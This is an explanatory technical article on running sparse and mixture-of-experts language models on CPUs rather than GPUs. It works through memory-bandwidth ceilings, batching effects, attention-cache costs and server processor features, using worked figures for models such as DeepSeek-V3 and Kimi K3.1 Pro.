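# Running sparse neural networks on CPUs instead of GPUs

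## Dense models, sparse models and the two kinds of processor

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through multiplications and additions that use a large set of numbers learned in training, called parameters or weights. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every input. A sparse model uses only some of them, either because most are permanently zero or because the network selects which ones to use for each input. Nearly all large models of both kinds run on accelerators, which are chips built mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU). The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer or server can do the same arithmetic, but it is usually many times slower on dense models. The gap may be smaller for sparse models because they need less arithmetic and leave most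 of the memory untouched. The size of the reduction depends on the kind of sparsity and on how many people use the model at once.

### What a language model computes for each token

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each into a list of D numbers, where D is usually several thousand, and passes that list up through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Three matrices turn the token's list into a query, a key and a value; the model scores the query against the keys of the earlier tokens and mixes their values in proportion to the scores; a fourth matrix converts the mixture back into D numbers. The feed-forward layer then works on each token separately. In most current designs it has three matrices:

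$$y = \big(\sigma(xW_1)\odot(xW_2)\big)W_3$$

Here x is the token's list of D numbers, W₁ and W₂ each expand it to F intermediate values, σ is a simple function applied to each value, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and W₃ shrinks the result back to D numbers. Each of the F positions is a neuron.

The feed-forward layer has 3DF parameters and attention has about 4D². Since F is typically about 4D, the feed-forward layer has about three times as many parameters as attention. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives an example with D = 4,096 and 64 layers. That model has roughly 16 billion parameters, a quarter of them in attention. Most work on sparsity therefore targets the feed-forward layer.

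Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a dense model does about two operations per parameter, or some 32 billion per token in this example. (Scoring the query against earlier keys comes on top, and matters mostly for long texts.)

A model answers a request in two phases. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and caches the keys and values of every token to avoid recomputing them. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each token has to pass through every layer before the next can start. Batch size, the number of requests processed together, matters most in decode. With a single request, the processor uses each parameter it fetches from memory for only two operations, but with a batch of a hundred it uses each one for two hundred. Memory therefore limits decode speed for one user more than arithmetic does. Larger batches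 use the hardware better but make each user wait longer. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* treats this as the main trade-off in serving a model.

### Why dense models ended up on GPUs

A server CPU has dozens of cores, or a couple of hundred in the largest chips. Each core can run its own program, and uses much of its circuitry to predict which way the program will branch and to reorder instructions so that it stays busy. A GPU lacks most of that flexibility. How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs* describes it as a set of cores specialised in matrix multiplication, joined to fast memory. Nvidia's H100 has 132 such cores and the later B200 has 148, each containing many simple arithmetic units. In a talk that AI Engineer (2025) summarised, the speaker compared two threads per core on an AMD server CPU with more than 16,000 parallel threads on an H100.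 That comparison slightly overstates the GPU's parallelism, because the H100 figure is a count of arithmetic units, and not every thread advances on every cycle.

GPUs and CPUs also differ in their memory. According to Baseten's *3.1 GPU Architecture*, an H100 has 50 MB of shared cache (small, very fast memory on the chip itself), or about 3 KB per arithmetic unit. Each core in a current server CPU has a megabyte or more to itself. Off the chip, a GPU uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's R200 GPU has 288 GB of it, running at 20.5 TB/s, according to the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. A CPU server's main memory is far slower but can hold terabytes. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU–GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives prices of about $3 per gigabyte for ordinary server memory and about $30 for HBM.

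Dense matrix multiplication suits the GPU for two reasons. First, the number of operations grows faster than the amount of data. Multiplying an N×P matrix by a P×M matrix takes 2NPM operations on NP + PM numbers, so doubling every dimension multiplies the work by eight and the data by four. Large matrices therefore keep thousands of arithmetic units busy with relatively few memory fetches. Second, the order of operations never depends on the data, so one instruction can drive many units and the chip needs little control circuitry. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, slides for a talk at Stanford, similarly attributed the success of specialised chips in general to more arithmetic per memory access and less control overhead than a CPU.

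How To Scale Your Model attributes the dominance of matrix-multiplication architectures in large part to how well they scale on such hardware, so the fit exists partly because researchers chose networks that suited the chips they had. A sparse network, which skips most of its work, is a worse match. Running one involves choosing what to skip and then reading scattered pieces of memory, and a CPU's flexible cores and large caches are good at both.

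### Four ways to do less work

Take one feed-forward layer of the example model, with 4,096 inputs, 16,384 neurons and about 200 million parameters.

Pruning permanently sets many of the weights to zero. At 90% weight sparsity, the layer keeps 20 million non-zero weights and uses the same ones for every input. They are scattered through the matrices, so the software has to store their positions as well as their values.

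In activation sparsity, the zeros are in the neurons' values instead of the weights. If σ is the rectifier, max(0, x), every negative value becomes exactly zero, and a neuron at zero contributes nothing to the output. Suppose nine neurons in ten are zero for a given token. The processor still has to multiply by all of W₁ to find out which ones, but it can then skip nine-tenths of W₂ and W₃. It reads a third of the layer's weights plus a tenth of the remaining two-thirds, or 40%.

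Conditional selection of neurons is meant to avoid that first full multiplication. A predictor that takes little compute estimates which neurons will matter before the layer runs, and the processor computes only those. With the same one neuron in ten, the work falls to about 10% of the full amount plus the computation for the predictor. The predictor may leave out a neuron that matters to the output.

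Mixture-of-experts (MoE) routing chooses parameters in much larger blocks. An MoE model replaces the single feed-forward layer with many, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and the model runs the token through the few with the best scores and adds up their outputs. The parameters read for one token are the active parameters, and adding experts raises the total number of parameters without raising the active number. Designers mostly use this to build a bigger network, whereas people usually prune a network to reduce the computation it needs. Each expert is a small dense layer, which a GPU can multiply as well as a CPU can.

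Conditional computation is the general term for running only the parts of a network needed for the current input. Pruning doesn't count, because a pruned network leaves out the same weights every time. Dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random, doesn't count either. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (2015) classes it as "unconditional" because the choice of neurons doesn't depend on the input. As an example of conditional computation, the paper describes a network that computes only its vehicle detectors when an image seems likely to show a car.

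### Where conditional computation came from

The modern form of the idea dates from Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013). Bengio started from decision trees, which reach an answer by a series of yes-or-no questions. Each question discards part of the tree, so a tree with a million leaves needs about twenty. In most other learning methods, the computation needed for a prediction grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Bengio proposed that some neurons in a deep network should act as gates, producing true zeros that switch other neurons off. Unlike the branches of a tree, the gates would work in overlapping combinations, so different inputs could share parts of the network.

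Bengio pointed out that one layer of a language model already worked this way. It is a table with one vector for each word, and the model looks up only the words that appear in the text. The open problem was how to do the same in the rest of the network. Bengio also made two remarks that have held up. The first was that memory had become cheap enough, "at least on CPUs", to hold potentially huge models. The second was that sparse updates during training would lose most of their benefit when the machine processes many examples together, with the benefit shrinking roughly in proportion to the number of examples.

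Gates that output 0 or 1 are hard to train because their output does not respond to a tiny change in their parameters, and the usual training method relies on such responses to adjust the parameters. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) compared four ways around this problem. One was an unbiased but noisy estimate that relies on random gates. Another, the straight-through estimator, treats the hard gate during training as if it had passed the signal through unchanged. The paper tried these methods on a small version of conditional computation to test training, not speed.

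Davis and Arel (2013), in *Low-Rank Approximations for Conditional Feedforward Computation in Deep Neural Networks*, built a predictor of the kind described above. With rectifier neurons it only has to guess a sign, since a negative value will become zero anyway. They approximated each weight matrix W by the product of two thin matrices, U and V, multiplied the input by those, and kept only the neurons for which the result came out positive. For a layer with d inputs and h neurons, a rank-k approximation and a share α of active neurons, the saving is roughly

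$$\frac{2dh}{k(2d+2h-1)+2\alpha dh}$$

leaving aside the occasional cost of recomputing U and V. With 1,000 inputs, 600 neurons, rank 35 and one neuron in ten active, this comes to about a fivefold reduction in arithmetic. A perfect and free predictor would give tenfold.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with predictors of rank 50, 35 and 25 had an error rate of 1.43%, against 1.40% for the ordinary network. On street-view house numbers the error rose more, from 9.31% to 9.67% with the best predictor and to 19.40% with the coarsest. The speed gain was only theoretical, because Davis and Arel kept the prototype simple by computing every neuron and then zeroing the ones that the predictor had rejected.

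### Mixture-of-experts models today

Among very large models, the dominant form of sparsity is the coarse one, which selects whole experts instead of single neurons. Wang and colleagues call MoE a central design point for state-of-the-art language models. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, describes the common design, which routes each token to the top few experts in a large pool of small ones, sometimes with an extra expert that every token uses. The survey also covers designs with millions of tiny experts, which are closer to what Bengio had in mind, but the overhead of reading the weights, multiplying very small matrices and looking up the right experts is still too high for industrial use.

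A current example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or under 4%, are active, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot released its weights for anyone to download on 4 November 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* places the main change from its predecessor, Kimi K3, in some of the attention layers. In Kimi K3, each token uses 16 of 896 experts, plus two that all tokens share (Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*).

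CPUs are attractive for sparse models because the weights take up a lot of memory, but each token uses only a small part of them. At 4 bits per parameter, the precision at which Moonshot distributes Kimi K3, the weights fill about 1.4 TB. That much HBM, the amount on five R200 GPUs, costs about $42,000 at Wang and colleagues' rough prices, while the same amount of ordinary server memory costs $4,200. One token needs only about 52 GB of the weights. A model can also grow without needing more weights per token. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters that has 256 experts, up from 192 in the previous version, but still has 33 billion active parameters.

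However, the saving in memory reads is large only when batches are small. If a hundred requests each picked 16 of 896 experts at random, together they would need about five-sixths of the experts, and the server would read most of the model at every step.

### Three separate claims

People who argue for CPUs often conflate three claims, though the evidence can be strong for one and weak for another.

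One claim is that a sparse model on a CPU can beat a dense model on a GPU. Neural Magic, a company that sold software for running pruned networks, argued this in a 2023 conference talk, *Why GPU Clusters Don't Need to Go Brrr*. In the abstract, the company promised "GPU-class performance" on commodity CPUs after removing at least 95% of the weights from models such as BERT (a small language model from 2018) while keeping at least 99% of the original accuracy. If such a claim holds, it holds only for a given network at a given accuracy. It also compares a clever method on one chip with a plain method on the other, so it doesn't show how fast the sparse model would run on the GPU.

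A different claim is that a CPU can run a large sparse model fast enough for one user or a few, even if a GPU would be faster. Wang and colleagues take their standard for "fast enough" from cloud services, which is at least 20 tokens per second for each request and no more than 30 seconds before the first token appears. Their system supports the CPU-only version of the claim only in part, because it uses hybrid inference, running one model partly on CPUs and partly on one or two consumer GPUs.

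The most ambitious claim is that frontier training and mass serving could move off accelerators altogether. The important measure for both is the cost per token when the hardware is full, which requires large batches. With large batches, GPUs perform at their best and mixture-of-experts models lose most of their saving in memory reads. Training also takes about six operations per active parameter per token, compared with two for running the model. Getting 20 tokens a second for one person from a trillion-parameter model on a single server is therefore very little evidence for the claim.

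## Memory bandwidth as the limit on speed

A processor generates each token by fetching the active parameters from memory and doing arithmetic on them. These steps overlap, so the slower one determines the speed. When a CPU generates text for one user, fetching is the slower step, usually by a wide margin.

### The roofline model

Take a computation that needs F operations and reads N bytes, on a processor that can do at most P operations per second and read at most β bytes per second. It takes at least F/P seconds for the arithmetic and at least N/β seconds for the reading. Its speed in operations per second therefore cannot exceed

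$$\min(P,\; I\beta), \qquad I = F/N$$

I is the arithmetic intensity, the number of operations done per byte read. A graph of the speed limit against intensity rises in a straight line and then runs flat, like the edge of a roof, so engineers call this the roofline model. The line bends at I = P/β, the machine balance. A computation below that intensity is memory-bound, so faster arithmetic would not speed it up, while one above it is compute-bound and would not benefit from faster memory.

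*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (Poperszky, 2026) assumes round numbers for a modern CPU of one trillion operations per second and 50 GB/s of memory bandwidth, so the CPU can do 20 operations for each byte it reads from memory. A parameter stored in 4 bits (INT4) occupies half a byte and is used in two operations per token, so decoding for one user does 4 operations per byte. Memory can therefore keep only a fifth of the arithmetic units busy. Wang and colleagues put the ratio for current CPUs higher, at around 50 operations per byte, and compare it with about 2 for a single request, which is the figure for 8-bit weights.

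### From bandwidth to tokens per second

If memory sets the pace, the time per token is the number of bytes read divided by the bandwidth. Turned over, this gives a ceiling on speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \;\le\; \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{active parameters}\times\text{bytes per parameter}}$$

The speed limit set by memory bandwidth doesn't depend on the number of cores or on the total size of the model, as long as the model fits in memory.

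DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model that several groups have run on CPUs, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie et al., 2025) kept 17 billion parameters on a GPU and the other 654 billion, the routed experts, in the main memory of a server with two Intel Xeon processors. Each MoE layer has 256 routed experts, and every token uses 8 of them. One token therefore needs 8/256 of the 654 billion, or 20.4 billion parameters, which take up 10.2 GB at INT4. The two processors together can read 440 GB/s, so memory bandwidth limits the server to at most about 43 tokens per second. If every token needed all 654 billion parameters, the server would have to read 327 GB per token, and the limit would be about 1.3 tokens per second.

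Routing thus raises the limit 32-fold, the ratio of 256 to 8. The gain is smaller if the CPU also has to read the remaining 17 billion parameters, which are active for every token. It then reads about 18.5 GB per token, and the limit drops to 24 tokens per second. The gain also depends on the software reading only the experts the router picked. For Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, Poperszky calculates that this means reading about 24 MB per layer instead of 379 MB.

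Real systems run well under the ceiling the formula gives. KTransformers reached roughly 16 tokens per second with DeepSeek-V3 at INT4, with the CPU busy for 74% of the time. From this, Wang and colleagues calculated that the CPU read about 221 GB/s while busy, half the nominal 440 GB/s. The shortfall is partly because 440 GB/s is the sum of two processors each reading its own memory. Chen and colleagues measured 220 GB/s when a processor read its own memory but only 125 GB/s when it read the other's.

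The same calculation gives a lower maximum speed for the largest open models of late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro reads about 52 GB per token at INT4, so the Xeon server could not exceed 8.5 tokens per second even with perfect software. Reaching the 20 tokens per second that people expect from a cloud service would take just over 1 TB/s of memory bandwidth.

### A GPU with one user has the same problem

A GPU can do far more arithmetic than a CPU, but it uses an even smaller share of that capacity when serving one request. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) gives 20.3 trillion operations per second and 256 GB/s of memory bandwidth for a laptop version of Nvidia's RTX 3070, or about 79 operations per byte. INT4 decoding needs 4 operations per byte, so it could use about 5% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Nvidia's H100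 increased both arithmetic speed and bandwidth over the A100, but arithmetic speed increased more, so a larger share of decoding became memory-bound.

With one user, the difference in speed between a CPU and a GPU depends largely on their memory bandwidths. In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) calculate the maximum speed of a dense model with 70 billion parameters, which takes 38 GB at about 4 bits per parameter. On an Apple M4 Max, whose CPU and GPU share one memory, the maximum is 10 to 11 tokens per second, assuming a bandwidth of 400 GB/s. On an H100, with a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, it is about 90. The H100 has a little over eight times the bandwidth, and its maximum speed is higher by about the same factor.

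For one user and at equal precision, a sparse model on a CPU can therefore beat a dense one on a GPU only if it reads fewer bytes by a larger factor than the GPU's lead in bandwidth. The H100 has about 7.6 times the bandwidth of the Xeon server, and DeepSeek-V3 reads 18 times fewer bytes than a dense model of its size would, so on paper the CPU wins, with 24 tokens per second against 10. But the dense model would need several H100s to hold it, and if they split each layer between them, their bandwidths would add up and the CPU would lose its advantage. The R200 has about 47 times the server's bandwidth, so the dense model would be faster even with the bandwidth of a single GPU. GPUs can also run the sparse model, and at the H100's bandwidth DeepSeek-V3 has a ceiling of about 180 tokens per second.

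### What batching changes

When a dense model serves B requests together, its arithmetic intensity rises by a factor of B, to 4B operations per byte at INT4. A CPU with a balance of 20 reaches the bend in the roofline at five requests, and the laptop GPU with a balance of 79 reaches it at twenty. Until then, an extra request adds almost no time beyond what it takes to read its attention cache. Past the bend, arithmetic throughput limits speed, and the GPU's lead over the CPU is usually much larger in arithmetic than in memory bandwidth.

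Requests to an MoE model share fewer of the weights, because each token picks its own experts. Suppose a layer has E experts and each token uses k of them. The chance that one token passes over a particular expert is 1 − k/E. If tokens choose independently, the chance that all B tokens pass over it is that number to the power B. The expected number of different experts that the processor has to read is then

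$$E\left(1-\left(1-\frac{k}{E}\right)^{B}\right)$$

*MoESD* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and uses it to find the batch size at which nearly every expert is in use. For DeepSeek-V3, with E = 256 and k = 8, the processor reads 8 experts for one token, about 57 for eight tokens and about 163 for 32. Using 95% of the experts takes 95 tokens.

The table below applies the formula to the routed experts of DeepSeek-V3 at INT4, on the server with 440 GB/s. It counts only memory reads.

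| Requests decoded together | Distinct experts per layer | GB read per step | Ceiling for all requests (tokens/s) | Ceiling for each request (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 44 | 22 |
| 8 | 57 | 73 | 48 | 6 |
| 32 | 163 | 209 | 67 | 2.1 |
| 128 | 252 | 321 | 175 | 1.4 |

Going from one request to 32 raises the server's total output by a little over half and cuts each user's speed to a twentieth. Adding a second request nearly halves the speed of the first. Measured systems behave roughly this way. Wang and colleagues found that KTransformers slowed from 22.7 to 13.6 tokens per second per request when they added a second request.

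With 32 requests, the processor uses each expert it reads for only 1.6 tokens on average, so the intensity is still about 6 operations per byte. Once a batch of B requests uses all 256 experts, each expert processes B/32 tokens on average, and the intensity is B/8. On a CPU with a balance of 20, DeepSeek-V3 therefore becomes compute-bound at about 160 requests, compared with five for a dense model. Huang and colleagues conclude more generally that the sparser the MoE model, the longer it stays memory-bound as the batch grows.

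*Making Every Verified Token Count* (2026) distinguishes three regimes, and the table covers the first two. In the expert-unsaturated regime, each new token requires additional experts to be read from memory. In the expert-saturated regime, the processor is already reading nearly all the experts, so further tokens add little time until the processor reaches its arithmetic limit. Beyond that limit is the compute-bound regime, where a service with many users tries to operate.

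DeepSeek spreads its experts over many GPUs. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a deployment in which each GPU handles only two routed experts and one shared expert, so tokens from many requests pass through the same few weights. Each GPU averages 1,850 tokens per second in decode. A single server with one or two processors can't spread the experts out this way, since all 256 share the same memory and its bandwidth.

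### How far tokens really choose independently

The overlap formula assumes that every expert is equally likely to be selected and that each token's selection is independent of the others. Huang and colleagues justify the first assumption by arguing that developers train MoE models to spread the load evenly, because overloading a few experts would hurt both quality and speed. Their own counts on two smaller models fit the formula. *XShare* (Vankov, Ivkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a close match for DeepSeek-R1, which shares V3's architecture, at batch sizes of 8 and 32. At 64, it reports 95% of experts in use, while the formula predicts 87%.

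Those batches mix tokens from separate requests, but consecutive tokens of one text often need the same experts. *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Lan, 2026) recorded the routing of three models on Wikipedia articles. A token reused 36% of the previous token's experts in OLMoE, 48% in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 49% in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 12.5%, 6% and 12.5% under uniform routing. In Qwen3, which uses 8 of 128 experts, two consecutive tokens need about 12 different experts instead of the 15.5 the formula predicts.

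This matters for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The checked tokens form a batch from a single user's text. A dense model reads about as many weights in this pass as it does to generate one token, so each correct guess adds a token with almost no extra weight reads. An MoE model reads more weights in this pass than it does for one token, but fewer than the formula predicts.

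In *The Limits of Speculation*, Amankulov and Mamatin (2026) timed 925,752 such passes of Qwen3-Coder-30B on one A100. The number of distinct experts was the best single predictor of how long a pass took, as one would expect if the GPU spends its time reading weights. They describe the relationship as predictive, not causal.

Reading fewer bytes doesn't always take less time. Lan compared two routines for running the experts in a pass, on an Apple M4 Max and on an Nvidia gaming GPU. One handles each token separately and requests an expert again whenever another token needs it. The other groups the tokens by expert and reads each expert once. The grouping routine moved its bytes at only 32% to 75% of the simpler routine's rate, in part because on two of the three software engines the chip's cache served many of the repeated reads. Grouping was faster only once a pass had five to eight tokens,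 and in some configurations it never was. The formula therefore predicts the amount of data fairly well but the speed less well, at least for small numbers of tokens.

### Why prefill depends on arithmetic

During prefill, the model processes the prompt's tokens together as a batch. With 2,048 tokens, each routed expert of DeepSeek-V3 handles 64 of them on average. At INT4 that makes 256 operations per byte, well above the balance of either a CPU or a GPU. At 512 tokens the figure is 64, still just above the balance of 50 that Wang and colleagues give for CPUs. They report that arithmetic speed does become the limit on CPU-side expert work for prompts longer than about 512 tokens.

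Processing a prompt of 8,192 tokens takes about 600 trillion operations, two for each of 37 billion active parameters per token. A CPU that performs one trillion operations per second would need ten minutes. Chen and colleagues wrote routines for AMX, the small matrix unit inside each core of recent Intel server CPUs, and reached 21.3 trillion operations per second on one processor. Two such processors would need at least 14 seconds. KTransformers takes about 20 seconds for a prompt of that length, with a GPU doing the attention. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer card, has a rated peak of 419 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it could do the arithmetic in under two seconds if the weights were already in its memory.

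AMX does not speed up decode, because the cores are already waiting for data. Chen and colleagues found that Intel's older vector instructions, AVX-512, were faster whenever an expert had four or fewer tokens to process, because AMX loads full blocks of a matrix even when there is little to multiply. Their software switches between the two. A CPU that decodes at an acceptable speed may therefore be very slow on long prompts, which a single figure for tokens per second does not show.

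### Fewer bytes per token: active parameters and bits

Making a model run faster on a CPU requires reducing the amount of data read from memory for each token. One way is to use fewer active parameters. The Korean model A.X K2, which has 33 billion, could reach about 27 tokens per second at INT4 on the 440 GB/s server, compared with 8.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The roofline can't be used to predict how much quality is lost with fewer active parameters, because that depends on training.

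Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, also raises this ceiling. For DeepSeek-V3's routed experts on that server, the ceiling is about 11 tokens per second at 16 bits, 22 at 8 bits and 43 at 4 bits. Real gains are smaller because reading the experts is only part of the work. Wang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at its original 8-bit precision on a faster server with two GPUs and reached 21.5 tokens per second. A mixed format of mostly 4-bit weights cut the model from roughly 670 GB to 404 GB and raised the speed to 28 tokens per second, a gain of 30%. They estimate that the CPU's expert work takes some 60% of decode time. Cutting that part by two-fifths would leave 76% of the original time, which is about what the measured gain implies.

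Ternary models use even fewer bits per weight. Each weight can only be −1, 0 or +1, which takes log₂3, or about 1.58 bits. Microsoft's BitNet is the best-known family. Its developers train the models under this restriction from the start, instead of rounding the weights of a finished model. BitNet b1.58 2B4T, from 2025, has about two billion weights that take up about 0.4 GB. A desktop CPU with 50 GB/s of memory bandwidth could read them 125 times a second. If someone trained a ternary model with the shape of DeepSeek-V3, generating each token would require reading 4 GB of routed experts, and the Xeon server's ceiling would rise to about 109 tokens per second.

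Arithmetic intensity rises as the number of bits falls, reaching about 10 operations per byte for ternary weights. That is still below a balance of 20, so by this count even a ternary model is memory-bound with one user. But the count omits the work of unpacking the weights into a form the processor can multiply, which can be the slower part. Wang and colleagues had this problem with 8-bit floating-point weights, for which CPUs have no native instructions. Their first routine converted the weights through 32-bit numbers and reached 678 GB/s on a server with a nominal bandwidth of 1,228 GB/s. A rewritten routine, which converts directly to 16 bits and applies the scale factors once per block, reached 947 GB/s.

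Low precision can also reduce accuracy. Koutsiaris (2026) lists the accuracy loss from 4-bit weights among the unsolved problems in *Daedalus-150M*, a small language model designed for CPUs.

### The attention cache in long contexts

The weights are not the only thing a model reads for each token. It also has to reread the cached keys and values of every earlier token, in every attention layer. Koutsiaris writes the bytes read per token, with t tokens of context, as

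$$M(t) = W + 2\,L\,h\,d\,b\;t$$

where W is the size of the active weights, L the number of attention layers, h the number of key-value heads (the separate sets of keys and values in each layer), d the length of each key or value and b the bytes per number. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) uses the same sum for GPUs and divides it by the peak bandwidth of HBM to get the shortest possible time per token.

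A dense model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers, eight key-value heads, and keys and values of 128 16-bit numbers each adds 131 KB to its cache for every token of context. The CPU has to read this cache from memory at each later step. At 32,768 tokens the cache takes up 4.3 GB, about as much as the model's weights at INT4. A desktop CPU with 50 GB/s of memory bandwidth would therefore generate at most 12 tokens per second when the cache is empty and at most 6 when it reaches that size.

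*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) points out that all the sequences in a batch share one fetch of the weights, but each has to reread its own cache, so attention stays memory-bound at any batch size. For a layer with separate caches on two GPUs, *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) estimates that as the batch grows, the arithmetic intensity levels off at 5 to 22 times below the machine balance, and that it could reach the balance only with contexts shorter than about 200 tokens. Long contexts therefore weaken one of the GPU's main advantages, its ability to make up for slow memory with large batches, although its memory is still faster than the CPU's.

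Model designers can shrink the cache in several ways. Several query heads can share one set of keys and values, which cuts h. DeepSeek-V3 compresses keys and values into a shorter list, which reduces the cache by up to 93.3%. Koutsiaris removed most of the attention layers. Daedalus-150M has full attention in only 6 of its 18 layers, and the other 12 use short convolutions, which look back only two tokens however long the text is. Koutsiaris also trained an ordinary model of the same size on the same data, with attention in all 24 layers, and the two were about equal in quality. At 2,048 tokens of context, the ordinary model reads 132 MB per token and Daedalus reads 113 MB. Based on bytes read alone, Daedalus should be 1.17 times as fast, but it was 1.76 times as fast.

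Koutsiaris attributes the difference to two things the formula omits. Higher bandwidth doesn't shorten the time attention spends waiting on individual memory accesses, and the ordinary model has a third more layers, each with fixed overhead. This is one small model on one kind of workload, but it shows that two models reading similar amounts of data can run at quite different speeds. In KTransformers the GPU handles attention, so the waiting mostly affects the GPU and the CPU's bandwidth is left for the experts.

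## What a CPU server needs

### Memory channels, capacity and cache

A server processor reads its main memory through several channels, each delivering 8 bytes per transfer, so its rated bandwidth is the number of channels times the transfer rate times 8 bytes. AMD lists up to 16 channels at 12,800 million transfers per second (MT/s) for its EPYC 9006 processors, or 1,638 GB/s per processor. It lists 845 GB/s for Intel's Xeon 6 and Arm's AGI CPU. The 256-core model at the top of AMD's range has a list price of $14,904, and TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* gives its launch date as the fourth quarter of 2026. Intel (2026) says its next Xeon, Diamond Rapids, will also have 16 channels at 12,800 MT/s. ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) dates it to 2027.

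The last column below divides the rated bandwidth by the 52 GB that Kimi K3.1 Pro reads per token at INT4.

| Server processor | Most cores | Channels × MT/s | Rated GB/s per processor | Ceiling for Kimi K3.1 Pro (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD EPYC 9006 | 256 | 16 × 12,800 | 1,638 | 31 |
| Intel Diamond Rapids (2027) | 256 | 16 × 12,800 | 1,638 | 31 |
| Intel Xeon 6 with performance cores | 128 | 12 × 8,800 | 845 | 16 |
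| Arm AGI CPU | 136 | 12 × 8,800 | 845 | 16 |

These ratings assume the fastest modules, MRDIMMs, in every channel. In *Agentic AI* (2026), a comparison of server processors, AMD tested its 256-core chip with ordinary DDR5-8000 modules, which lower the rating to 1,024 GB/s. Measured bandwidth is lower still. *CoX-MoE* (Son, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory bandwidth of Intel's Xeon Platinum 8452Y at about 300 GB/s, but Chen and colleagues measured 220 GB/s on the same chip. If the EPYC also delivers about three quarters of its rating, the ceiling for Kimi K3.1 Pro drops from 31 tokens per second to about 23. The server could still reach the 20 that cloud users expect, but only if the software wastes almost nothing.

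Leaving memory channels empty also reduces bandwidth. In *HiNa-MoE*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured 234 GB/s on a Xeon with modules in all eight channels and 158 GB/s on a similar one with modules in six.

Memory capacity limits which models a server can hold. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 TB, or almost 90 GB per channel on a 16-channel processor, so one 64 GB module per channel would not be enough. AMD also plans a cheaper platform for the first half of 2027 with eight channels and two modules per channel, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD's 256-core EPYC 9996 Venice claims up to a 3.4x jump*. It could hold as much memory as the 16-channel platform but would have half the bandwidth.

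Cache can't make up for slow memory with a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, which reads 10.2 GB of routed experts for each token. The biggest EPYC 9006 has about 1 GB of shared cache, and Diamond Rapids will have 1.28 GB. For such models, the cache is mostly useful for inputs and intermediate results, which are small. A very small model such as BitNet b1.58 2B4T takes up only 0.4 GB, so a processor could in principle keep all of it in cache and avoid the memory limit, although this is harder because chip makers divide the cache among groups of cores.

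### AMX, AVX-512 and Arm's SME

Prefill depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth, so the processor's instructions matter too. AVX-512 is the usual way to speed up arithmetic on a server CPU. It works on 64-byte vectors, each holding 32 numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks. One instruction multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the products to running totals, for a total of 64 operations.

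AMX works on blocks instead of lists. Each core has eight tile registers of 1 KB and, according to Intel, a separate unit that multiplies them. A tile has 16 rows of 64 bytes, and each row holds 32 BF16 numbers. One instruction multiplies a tile of inputs by a tile of weights and adds the 16 × 16 results to a third tile, which stays in the core. That takes 16 × 16 × 32 multiplications and as many additions, or 16,384 operations. The instruction takes many clock cycles, so the gain in speed is smaller than these counts suggest. Son and colleagues put the peak speed of AMX at eight times that of AVX-512.

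The two input tiles need different layouts. Each row of one tile holds 32 consecutive values from the same token, which is how software normally stores them. Each row of the other must hold a pair of neighbouring weights for each of 16 outputs. Model files usually store all the weights of one output together, so those 16 pairs are thousands of numbers apart and the software has to regroup them first.

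Regrouping the weights at every use is slow. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for neural networks, does this through an Intel library. Chen and colleagues found that PyTorch reached 5.4 trillion operations per second on one processor, 7% of the theoretical peak, and they attributed the gap mainly to the memory layout. KTransformers regroups the weights once, when it loads the model, and cuts them into blocks that fit each core's own cache, which made it four times as fast as PyTorch. But standard GPU libraries can't use weights in the AMX arrangement, so to move an expert to a GPU, the software has to convert its weights back, keep a second copy or use special GPU routines.

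Among Intel's Xeon 6 server chips, only those with performance cores have AMX. The versions with up to 288 efficiency cores have only AVX2, an older and narrower set of vector instructions, according to an overview by Intel. *Striking the Right Balance between Compute and Copy* (2025) gives a peak of 784 trillion 8-bit operations per second for AMX on the performance-core version. AMD's chips have AVX-512 but no matrix unit. A buyer in late 2026 has to choose between AMD's faster memory, which helps decode, and Intel's matrix units, which help prefill.

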